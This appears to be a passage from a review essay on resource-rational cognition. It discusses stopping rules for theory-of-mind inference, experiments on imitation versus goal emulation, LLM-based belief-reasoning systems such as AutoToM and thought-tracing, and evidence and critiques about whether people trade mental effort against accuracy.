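Entropy measures uncertainty. It is zero when one answer is certain and 0.693 when two answers are equally likely. If the score is below −0.693, the system adds another variable or considers an earlier moment in the story.

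In one story, a florist sees fresh roses, a monkey damages them without the florist noticing, and the florist starts arranging the bouquet. The system must judge whether the florist thinks the roses are fresh. Its first model includes two hidden variables, what the florist saw and what the florist believes, and gives each answer a probability of 0.5. The model's score is −0.693 − 0.04 = −0.733, which is too low for the system to stop. The system then takes into account the florist's goal and the act of arranging the roses. The probability of the right answer rises to 0.97 and the score to −0.195, so the system stops.

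Across five sets of test questions, this selective approach, which uses a stopping rule that takes little compute, was right 80.9 per cent of the time and used about 11,300 tokens (the fragments of text that a language model processes) per question. A version that always considered the whole story was right 78.0 per cent of the time and used 21,600 tokens. One that considered only the last moment was right 68.7 per cent of the time and used 7,200.

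The rule has two weaknesses. It rewards confidence, so the search will stop early when the model is confident but wrong. And the penalty of 0.02 per variable stays the same whether a mistake is trivial or disastrous.

### Copying instead of inferring

An observer who only wants to know what to do can also copy the other person, which takes little thought. The alternative, which psychologists call emulation, is to infer the other person's goal and then find one's own way to reach it.

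Charpentier, Iigaya and O'Doherty (2019), in *Neuro-computational account of arbitration between imitation and emulation during human observational learning*, designed a game to separate the two. Participants watched another player choose between slot machines that gave out coloured tokens in visible proportions. Only one colour was valuable at any time, and only the other player knew which. On a third of the trials the participants chose for themselves. One machine was always out of use, but which one varied, so copying the player's recent choices and pursuing the valuable colour could lead to different machines.

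The participants' choices showed signs of both strategies. The best-fitting of nine models shifted between the strategies according to how reliable each strategy's predictions were, and it predicted 76.5 per cent of choices in the first group of 30 people. The published version, *A Neuro-computational Account of Arbitration between Choice Imitation and Goal Emulation* (2020), reports that the findings held in a second group.

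Reliability is a plausible rule that takes little effort to use, because a person can keep track of it without estimating how much effort each strategy requires. But it differs from the break-even condition, because someone who followed it would infer goals whenever goals were easy to read, even when copying would have earned just as much.

Levy, Roberts-Gaal and Cushman, in *No Evidence for Cost-Benefit Arbitration Between Social Learning Strategies*, tested whether cost also matters. They first ran simulations to find when goal inference earns more than copying. Its advantage was larger when actions had predictable results. The advantage over an imitator who gradually learns which actions the other person favours was greatest when the valuable outcome changed every five to ten rounds. With less frequent changes the imitator had time to catch up, and with more frequent changes neither strategy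 worked well.

They then ran a fishing game under these favourable conditions, with 226 participants in the final sample. Each boat mostly caught one kind of fish, and a mentor who knew which fish was valuable always chose the best boat available. At the start of each block, participants saw the mentor take a boat with a 20 per cent chance of the valuable fish when the alternative had no chance, then a boat with an 80 per cent chance, then the 20 per cent boat again. Participants then chose between those two boats. An imitator would take the 20 per cent boat, which the mentor chose more often and most recently, while someone who had worked out which fish was valuable would take the 80 per cent boat.

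Participants made the choice that fits goal inference 62 per cent of the time. In half of the blocks, the valuable fish was worth ten times as much, but this made no detectable difference. The estimated weight on goal inference was about 0.64 in both kinds of block.

The break-even condition helps explain why this result is hard to interpret. Higher stakes change the best strategy only if the cost of inference falls between the break-even thresholds for the lower and higher rewards. With a gain of 0.087 per check, for example, a tenfold rise in the reward matters only if a check costs between 0.087 and 0.87 times the lower reward. Below that range people should infer goals at either reward level, and above it they should copy at either level. Levy and colleagues suggest that the inference was so easy that participants didn't need to ration it. There were only three kinds of fish, the mentor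 never made a mistake, and participants could see which boat caught what. If so, most failures to infer the goal probably came from lapses of attention or confusion, which they also mention.

Copying may not take less mental effort than the alternative. Levy and colleagues cite research suggesting that people often track others' mental states automatically. They also note that other primates mainly emulate goals, while faithful imitation is distinctively human. By contrast, *From Theory of Mind to Theory of Environment* (2026) says that some non-human primates rely on a simpler theory of mind that avoids simulating counterfactual situations, and that the effort of such simulation is partly why people consider only goals they already know.

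Copying also requires choosing whom to copy. Taylor-Davies, Droop and Lucas (2023), in *Selective imitation on the basis of reward function similarity*, note that indiscriminate imitation is unlikely to work when people want different things. They suggest that people copy those who seem to share their preferences, and judge who does from sparse evidence by sorting others into types. A brief inference about someone's type could then replace a separate inference about the goal of every action.

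### Language models that propose, and a step that checks

In 2025, several AI systems divided the work in the same way for stories and videos. A language model proposed what a person might believe or want, and a second step weighed the proposals. The systems' results give some idea of what checking adds when the proposals are already good.

*AutoToM* uses GPT-4o, OpenAI's 2024 language model. GPT-4o alone answered 63.4 per cent of the questions correctly, and the full system answered 80.9 per cent, with about 30 calls to the model per question. The full system used about 64,000 extra tokens for each additional right answer, ignoring the small number that a direct answer uses.

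The number of tokens used per additional right answer varies with the questions. In BigToM, a set of short stories like the one about the florist, GPT-4o was right 82.4 per cent of the time on its own, and the system added only 4.5 percentage points, at about 144,000 tokens per additional right answer. In MMToM-QA, which follows people searching a home for objects, the system used twice as many tokens per question but added 31.5 points, at about 46,000 tokens per additional right answer. Checking gained more per token on the harder questions, where direct answers failed more often.

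These gains come from the whole procedure, including the choice of what to model. Kim, Sclar and colleagues (2025) measured the weighing step separately in *Hypothesis-Driven Theory-of-Mind Reasoning for Large Language Models*. Their method, thought-tracing, keeps four hypotheses about a person's thoughts, written in ordinary language. After each action, the language model rates how likely the action is under each hypothesis, on a six-point scale from "very likely" to "very unlikely". The ratings become weights, and the method resamples only when a few hypotheses hold most of the weight.

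Thought-tracing raised GPT-4o's score from 59.5 to 76.0 per cent on one set of questions about true and false beliefs. On MMToM-QA, it raised GPT-4o's score from 56.5 to 60.0 per cent but lowered that of Llama 3.3, another language model, from 47 to 44 per cent. Giving all the hypotheses equal weight lowered scores by between 0 and 9 points across three language models and three sets of questions. Removing a different step, in which the model works out what the person could perceive, usually lowered scores more, by up to 20.8 points.

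Weighing may have only a modest effect partly because the language model is given the person's latest action before it proposes anything. Its proposals are therefore already partly checked, unlike those in Block Words, which ignore most of the agent's moves. But the latest action can also count twice, because Kim and colleagues don't divide the weights by the probability of proposing each hypothesis. Most commercial language models don't provide the figures needed to do this. If the four-word observer drew from the posterior and then weighted by the likelihood again, the probability of "make" would fall from 0.055 to 0.006.

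Ying, Truong and colleagues (2025), in *Language-Informed Synthesis of Rational Agent Models*, separate the two jobs further. A language model turns a description and a series of images into a formal model of the situation and the agent, and a separate program does the inverse planning. When they had the language model answer directly from the same formal model, its judgments were significantly less like people's. They measured similarity to human answers, so the result shows that the explicit calculation makes the system more human-like, but not necessarily more accurate.

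Checking each guess more accurately also takes more computation. *Overcoming Multi-step Complexity in Multimodal Theory-of-Mind Reasoning* (Zhang, Ouyang and colleagues, 2025) uses language models to estimate how probable each action is under each goal and belief. Without special training, a model with 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) scored 65.2 per cent on MMToM-QA, and one with 405 billion scored 69.4 per cent, a gain of about four points for roughly fifty times the computation per token. Training small models on the task and using them to steer the large one raised the score to 81.3 per cent, which is 4.6 points above the best earlier method but below the 93 per cent that people score.

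Much stronger language models have since replaced the ones in these tests. As direct answers improve, an explicit check has fewer mistakes to correct, so a procedure that was worth the extra computation with GPT-4o may not be with a newer model unless the questions are harder or the checks take less computation.

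## Whether people make these trade-offs

The idea that people use their mental resources well rests on three claims: they sample hypotheses, they take few samples, and they take more when a delay does little harm or a right answer is valuable. Evidence for one claim doesn't establish the others, because someone could draw hundreds of samples, or always draw two whatever the stakes.

### Evidence that individuals sample

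Group averages can't show whether individuals sample. Suppose people learn to sort objects into categories A and B, two rules fit the training examples equally well, and the rules disagree about all seven test objects. If people weigh both rules and toss a coin for each object, they will produce all 128 possible patterns of answers equally often. If each person instead picks one rule at random and sticks to it, the group will produce only two patterns. In both cases, half the people put any given object in A, so the averages are the same.

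Goodman and colleagues used this difference in their work on rule learning. According to Vul and colleagues, they reanalysed the answers of more than 100 people and found that averaging over all the rules predicted individuals' patterns poorly, even with an allowance for random slips. Each person seemed to apply one rule or a few, and the more probable rules were more common across the group. Random slips would rarely produce a consistent pattern across seven answers, so this is good evidence that individuals held only part of the posterior. It doesn't show when they sampled, because they may have settled on a rule during training, as a win-stay, lose-sample learner does, and kept it.

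The everyday predictions that Griffiths and Tenenbaum collected provide weaker evidence. One question was how long a cake will bake if it has already been in the oven for 45 minutes. If people worked out the best prediction and made small errors, their answers would cluster around it. Instead, the spread of answers roughly matched the spread of the posterior across seven kinds of quantity, although predictions of life spans varied less than the posterior. But the answers came from different people, and someone who bakes sponges will give a different answer from someone who bakes fruit cakes even if neither of them samples.

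Edward Vul and Harold Pashler asked people about obscure quantities, such as the share of the world's airports that are in the United States, and later asked the same people for a second guess. The average of a person's two guesses was more accurate than either guess alone, so their errors partly cancelled. Someone who computed a single best answer would have repeated it. The errors were not fully independent, though Vul and colleagues describe them that way. An immediate second guess helped only about a tenth as much as a guess from another person, and a second guess three weeks later helped about a third as much. If everyone drew independent samples from the same beliefs, a second guess would help as much as a stranger's. More probably, people sample from their own beliefs, which contain errors that more sampling can't remove, and remember their first guess for a while.

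### Evidence that the samples are few

Much of the evidence on how many samples people use comes from experiments on probability matching, in which participants repeatedly predict which of two outcomes will happen next. If one outcome happens 70 per cent of the time, the best strategy is to predict it every time, but many people predict it about 70 per cent of the time. People would do the same if they based each prediction on a single outcome they recalled or imagined.

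A person who draws more samples should choose the likelier outcome more often. If they sample until one outcome leads by T, the stopping rule described earlier implies that

T = ln[s ÷ (1 − s)] ÷ ln[p ÷ (1 − p)],

where p is the probability of the likelier outcome and s is the share of predictions that favour it. When p is 0.7, a share of 0.7 gives T = 1, and a share of 0.845 gives T = 2.

However, this formula is also a standard choice rule, which the psychologist R. Duncan Luce published in 1959, and his rule doesn't require sampling. Someone who knows p exactly but chooses somewhat erratically can produce the same shares. Choice shares can therefore show how many samples people take only if other evidence, such as the patterns in rule learning, has established that they sample.

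The estimates also assume that samples are independent. If each sample resembles the one before, as in the step-by-step method behind the anchoring model, many samples carry only as much information as a few independent ones. With a correlation of 0.8 between successive samples, 90 samples are equivalent to about ten independent ones. When a model fits people best with two samples, as in Block Words or the simulations of Mozer and colleagues, that number describes how variable their answers are, and people may have drawn more than two.

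### Stakes and samples across 25 studies

Vul and colleagues looked for a link between stakes and the number of samples in 25 studies of probability matching. They measured the stakes of each study by how much more a participant would earn per prediction by always choosing the likelier outcome than by matching, which works out as

(payoff for a right answer − payoff for a wrong one) × (2p − 1) × (1 − p).

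When p is 0.7 and a right answer earns 5 cents and a wrong one nothing, the stakes are 0.6 cents per prediction. The researchers then used participants' choices and the formula for T to estimate how many samples participants took.

The two quantities rose together, with a correlation of 0.61 between their logarithms (95 per cent confidence interval 0.28 to 0.81). Differences in stakes therefore account for about 37 per cent of the variation between studies in the logarithm of the number of samples. Vul and colleagues also cite an earlier finding by David Shanks and others that people come closer to the best strategy with more training and larger rewards.

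This correlation is suggestive, but it is across studies, not individual people. Laboratories that paid more may also have trained participants for longer or recruited more motivated ones. Both measures also depend on p, so the way they were calculated could account for some of the correlation, in either direction. And because Luce's rule fits the choices equally well, people may choose less erratically when more money is involved without drawing more samples.

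### Experiments that change the price of time or error

An experiment can avoid the problem of comparing studies by varying the penalties for time and error for each participant. *Empirical evidence for resource-rational anchoring and adjustment* (Lieder, Griffiths and Huys, 2018) did this with the anchoring effect. Participants saw a bus timetable and examples of past delays, then predicted when a passenger would depart. They could earn up to 100 points per prediction. In some blocks they lost 30 points for every second they took, in some they lost 10 points for every unit of error, and in others both penalties or neither applied.

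The researchers estimated how far predictions moved from a starting guess towards the actual departure time. In the first experiment, with 24 participants after exclusions, they inferred the starting guess from the answers. In the second, with 43 participants, they supplied a starting guess by first asking whether the passenger would leave before or after a given time.

| Cost of time | Cost of error | Adjustment from own starting guess | Adjustment from supplied starting guess |
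|---|---|---|---|
| none | none | 43.6% | 30.0% |
| none | high | 57.8% | 44.4% |
| high | none | 19.6% | 24.5% |
| high | high | 42.5% | 32.0% |

Every comparison goes in the direction the theory predicts, whether people started from their own guess or from a supplied one. The gap between the scores and 100 per cent is harder to interpret. Actual departure times varied randomly around the best forecast, so even a perfect forecaster would have scored below 100. A low score might also reflect participants who barely looked at the timetable rather than participants who stopped adjusting early. Lieder and colleagues point out that they used only two levels of each cost, so people may have switched between a fast mode and a slow one instead of varying the number of adjustments gradually.

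In *Falsifying the Insufficient Adjustment Model*, Röseler, Incerti and colleagues question whether adjustment happens at all, and report no evidence that people move from an anchor in one direction. This counts more against the traditional account, in which people move gradually towards the answer and stop too soon, than against the sampling model, whose random steps can go either way. The costs still have an effect, whatever process produces it.

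In *Incorporation of a Cost of Deliberation Time in Perceptual Decision Making*, Kira, Zylberberg and Shadlen (2025) had four people judge whether a cloud of dots was drifting left or right. Participants gained a point for each right answer, lost one for each error, and were told to earn as many points per minute as they could. Partway through, the researchers began to penalize slow decisions without telling participants, by cancelling trials that ran past a randomly chosen deadline. They set the deadlines to cancel about a tenth of trials if a participant kept to the old pace. Participants became faster and less accurate, even on trials that had no deadline.

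Kira and colleagues used choices and response times to estimate how much evidence each person required before answering. The requirement fell as a trial went on, and it fell more steeply once time pressure increased. This makes sense when trials vary in difficulty, because a trial that is still undecided after a second or two is probably hard, and looking longer will help little. The falling thresholds were close to the policy that would earn the most points, although their shape differed from person to person. Each participant completed 40 sessions of about 234 trials, so the estimates are detailed, but there were only four participants, and they sampled evidence on a screen rather than hypotheses.

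People also economise in other ways when costs change. In *Regulating Memory Use* (2026), 60 people copied a model that they could look back at. When looking back was more costly, they held 1.60 items in memory at a time instead of 1.30. *Time pressure changes how people explore and respond to uncertainty* studied 99 people choosing among uncertain rewards. Under time pressure, they paid less attention to uncertainty, pursued high rewards less consistently and repeated earlier choices more often. The paper interprets this as sensitivity to the cost of computation, but someone who always reasoned the same way might also choose worse if a deadline interrupted them.

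Changes in reward have had less consistent effects. *Biased expectations about future choice options predict sequential economic decisions* (2024) studied people who saw options one at a time and decided when to stop and take one. Participants looked at more options when the sequence was longer, but not when only the three best options paid anything. An ideal observer would have looked at more in that case too. In Levy and colleagues' fishing game, a tenfold increase in the value of the right fish also made no detectable difference. People may find it easier to respond to a time charge, because they can hurry when they lose points every second, whereas responding to a payoff scheme requires working out that more samples would help.

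Even when people adjust how much information they gather, they often miss the best amount. *Active information sampling in health and disease*, a 2025 review, describes tasks in which people gather more information than is worthwhile and others in which they gather too little. Resource-rational models can allow for this by including factors the experimenter didn't set, such as boredom or the effort of concentrating, but then the researcher needs separate evidence of those factors.

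### Half the weight on the evidence

Experiments on belief updating show how far people's answers are from Bayes' rule when the calculation is simple. Typically, a researcher draws coloured chips from one of two bags whose contents participants know, and participants report how probable it is that the chips came from each bag. With two hypotheses, Bayes' rule multiplies the prior odds by the likelihood ratio. Taking logarithms turns this into a sum, and the researcher can estimate the weights people give to its two parts:

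ln(reported odds) = a × ln(likelihood ratio) + b × ln(prior odds).

In exact Bayesian inference, the weight on new evidence, a, and the weight on prior beliefs, b, are both 1. Zhu and colleagues reproduced a meta-analysis, based on data that the economist Daniel Benjamin collected from eight papers, in which a averaged 0.47 and b averaged 0.90. These averages exclude one paper that had no standard errors. People gave new evidence about half the weight it deserved and their prior beliefs nearly full weight.

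Suppose one bag has 70 per cent red chips and another has 30 per cent, and the prior probability that a chip was drawn from the first bag is 0.6. If the chip is red, Bayes' rule raises that probability to 0.78. The weights from the meta-analysis raise it only to 0.68.

The information-cost account, in which λ sets the penalty for changing one's beliefs, predicts that a = 1 ÷ (1 + λ) and b = 1. The estimated weight on evidence, a = 0.47, corresponds to a λ of about 1.13. But any weight between 0 and 1 corresponds to some λ, so the low weight on evidence supports the account only weakly. The prediction for b is stricter because it doesn't depend on λ, and the estimate of 0.90, with a confidence interval from 0.88 to 0.91, is below the predicted value.

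The textbook chapter *Computational Foundations of Cognitive Neuroscience* treats the shortfall as small enough to ignore. Measurement error may explain it. When participants report their beliefs after every chip, researchers use each report as the prior for the next one. If about a tenth of the variation in those reports were random error, a true weight of 1 would appear as roughly 0.9. Neglecting base rates would also lower b, so the averages can't separate the two explanations.

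A sampling account's predictions depend on where the samples come from. People who drew directly from the posterior and reported the share of samples for each bag would be right on average, so they wouldn't underweight the evidence. If they also moderated extreme answers because a few samples don't justify certainty, they would shrink both weights by about the same factor, which doesn't match 0.47 and 0.90.

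People who draw from the prior and weight each sample by the evidence come much closer. Let the two bags be equally likely beforehand, and let the observer draw two hypotheses and then see a red chip. A quarter of the time both draws are the first bag, and the observer gives it a probability of 1. Half the time there is one draw of each, and the observer gives the first bag 0.7. The average is

0.25 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.60,

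which corresponds to an evidence weight of 0.48. If the prior is 0.6 instead, the average is 0.70, and the weight on the prior comes out close to 1. This matches the meta-analysis about as well as the information-cost formula does. However, half of this observer's individual answers would express complete certainty after one chip, which is hard to believe of real people unless they moderate their answers as well.

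The two accounts differ more clearly in their predictions for when the same person faces the same problem again. A sampler's answers should vary, but less so as they take more samples. The information-cost formula gives the same answer every time, so it needs an extra source of noise to explain variation. Both accounts predict that the weight on evidence will rise towards 1 as the cost of thinking falls. An experiment that repeated problems under several prices of time could therefore test them against each other, which a meta-analysis of average weights can't do.

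### Can any behaviour look optimal?

Rahnev gives the example of people who underuse probabilities that an experimenter has told them. A modeller can describe them as choosing optimally with a distorted internal picture of the probabilities, but this description will also fit people who choose badly with a more accurate picture. Rahnev argues that a model should have no free parameters if it is meant to show that people are rational, and very few papers test such models.

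Some results also follow from the assumptions about cost alone. In the simulations of *Pause before action*, the total benefit of thinking keeps growing when thinking is free, but peaks and then declines when the researchers add a cost that rises steadily with time. Such a peak therefore doesn't show that people have this kind of cost. Researchers also can't assume that effort is unpleasant. *Fluctuations in Sequential Many-Alternative Decisions Reveal Strategies Beyond Immediate Reward Maximisation* points out that people do difficult sudoku puzzles for pleasure, and suggests that bored participants may choose strategies that take more effort than the task's rewards justify.

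Lieder and Griffiths ask for evidence or tests of any assumed cost. They also defend assuming optimality as a way to work out people's mental processes and their limits together, since many combinations of the two would otherwise explain the same behaviour. This assumption is useful for generating hypotheses, but if a researcher infers a cost by assuming that behaviour is optimal, that cost can't then help to show that the behaviour is optimal. The bus experiments are more convincing because the researchers set the costs themselves and predicted the direction of each change.

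### Updating in the wrong direction

Limited resources can explain why people change their beliefs too little, but it is harder to see how they could explain why people change them in the wrong direction. The philosopher Eric Mandelbaum and colleagues raised two such cases in a commentary on Lieder and Griffiths's article.

One is belief polarisation. In a 1975 experiment by the psychologist Daniel Batson, people who believed that Jesus was the Son of God read an invented news report that newly found letters showed the Bible to be a fraud. Those who didn't believe the report kept their faith unchanged, while the faith of those who accepted it grew stronger. The other is the size–weight illusion, in which the smaller of two equally heavy objects feels heavier, although larger things usually weigh more. In an extreme version, people lifted a 250-gram box, then lifted it together with two 30-gram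 boxes. The single box felt heavier than all three together.

These cases are a serious problem for the information-cost formula. Its weight on evidence always lies between 0 and 1, so a person who follows it can respond too weakly but never shift their belief in the wrong direction.

Lieder and Griffiths offer a Bayesian explanation of the illusion, in which people estimate an object's volume and density separately, pull each estimate towards what is typical, and multiply the two. As an example with invented numbers, suppose a typical object has the volume of two boxes and a density of 175 grams per box, and people move their volume estimates three-quarters of the way towards the typical value and their density estimates halfway. The single box then seems to have a volume of 1.75 and a density of about 213, which makes 372 grams. The three boxes have a volume of 3 and a density of 103, but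 seem to have 2.25 and 139, which makes 313 grams, so the single box seems heavier.

A Bayesian observer could therefore experience the illusion, but only if it were very unsure about the size of boxes in plain view. *Computational Foundations of Cognitive Neuroscience* likewise argues that judgments moving away from typical values can be consistent with Bayesian inference, given certain assumptions about how the brain encodes magnitudes. Both explanations depend on assumptions about perception that need their own evidence.

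Lieder and Griffiths reply that other researchers have already published rational explanations of belief polarisation. A common one is that people who receive unwelcome evidence conclude that its source is unreliable. Mandelbaum and colleagues had already objected that this can't apply to people who accepted the report. Lieder and Griffiths don't answer that objection, so Batson's result remains a problem for the view that people update their beliefs rationally within their limits.

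### A method or a theory of the mind

Rahnev compares human thought to running. People sprint 60 metres but jog 1,000, so they adapt to their limits. But a jogger is unlikely to run at exactly the best pace, though a model of that pace would still help a researcher understand the jogger. Similarly, resource-rational analysis may be useful even if people aren't resource-rational, and its successes don't show that they are.

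Lieder and Griffiths describe the assumption of optimality as a way to search through possible mental mechanisms, and accept that people may be far from rational in some situations. Rahnev notes that their original article nevertheless called people's decision mechanisms "surprisingly resource-rational", which is a claim about people. Lieder and Griffiths also concede that researchers may apply the method mainly where it works and leave failures unpublished, but say they have seen no sign of this.

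The computer scientist Ernest Davis and the psychologist Gary Marcus argued that a serious version of the theory must hold that people balance effort and accuracy optimally, and that common sense refutes this. Lieder and Griffiths reply that deciding how much to think also takes thought, so even a resource-rational person will sometimes act on impulse and sometimes think for too long. Their standard remains average performance across situations.

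That reply is reasonable, but it makes the theory harder to test. A researcher who finds a bad trade-off in one experiment must ask whether the same habit works well elsewhere, and nobody can list every situation a person has met, let alone those that shaped their ancestors. Lieder and Griffiths suggest, for example, that human memory may suit the problems of our evolutionary past, which rarely required remembering ten-digit numbers. Unless researchers specify the relevant environment beforehand, they can choose one afterward to fit the results, just as they can with the cost of thinking.

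### How people could find a good trade-off

Ma and Woodford also objected that the theory assumes evolution, development and learning have found the best mechanism but doesn't explain how. To recognise the best mechanism, a learner would need to know what its environment is like, which it can never fully learn from limited experience, especially if the environment is changing.

Lieder and Griffiths say that people's simple rules could come from evolution, experience or copying others. They are also developing models in which people learn which mental strategies are worth using from the results of their own thinking. These proposals could explain where good rules come from, but they don't establish how close a person would get to the best rule.

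In *"Just in Time" World Modeling Supports Human Planning and Reasoning*, Chen, Cheyette and colleagues (2026) study how people simplify a scene when planning a route through it. They propose a process that does well without searching for the best simplification. According to an earlier theory, people keep in mind the set of obstacles that best balances the quality of the plan against the load on memory. But scoring a simplified scene exactly requires comparing it with planning in the full scene, so finding the best simplification takes more computation than planning in the full scene.

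In the alternative model, the planner starts with almost nothing in mind and imagines moving towards the goal. At each step it looks a little way ahead, adds any obstacle in the path, and gradually forgets obstacles it hasn't needed for a while. In two experiments, participants had to uncover hidden obstacles with a mouse while planning. The model's predictions correlated with the share of people who uncovered each obstacle at 0.88 in one experiment and 0.95 in the other, compared with 0.65 and 0.74 for the theory that people choose the best simplification. Chen and colleagues also compared the methods on 40 randomly generated mazes, subtracting penalties for computation and memory from the quality of the plan. The alternative model scored highest for most combinations of penalties.

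The result suggests that people can make good trade-offs with a local rule that needs little computation, without ever weighing mental effort against its benefits. The rule works in these tasks because only nearby objects matter at each step and the whole scene stays in view. An onlooker inferring a stranger's goal can look again at the stranger's latest move, but has to think of the possible goals unaided.
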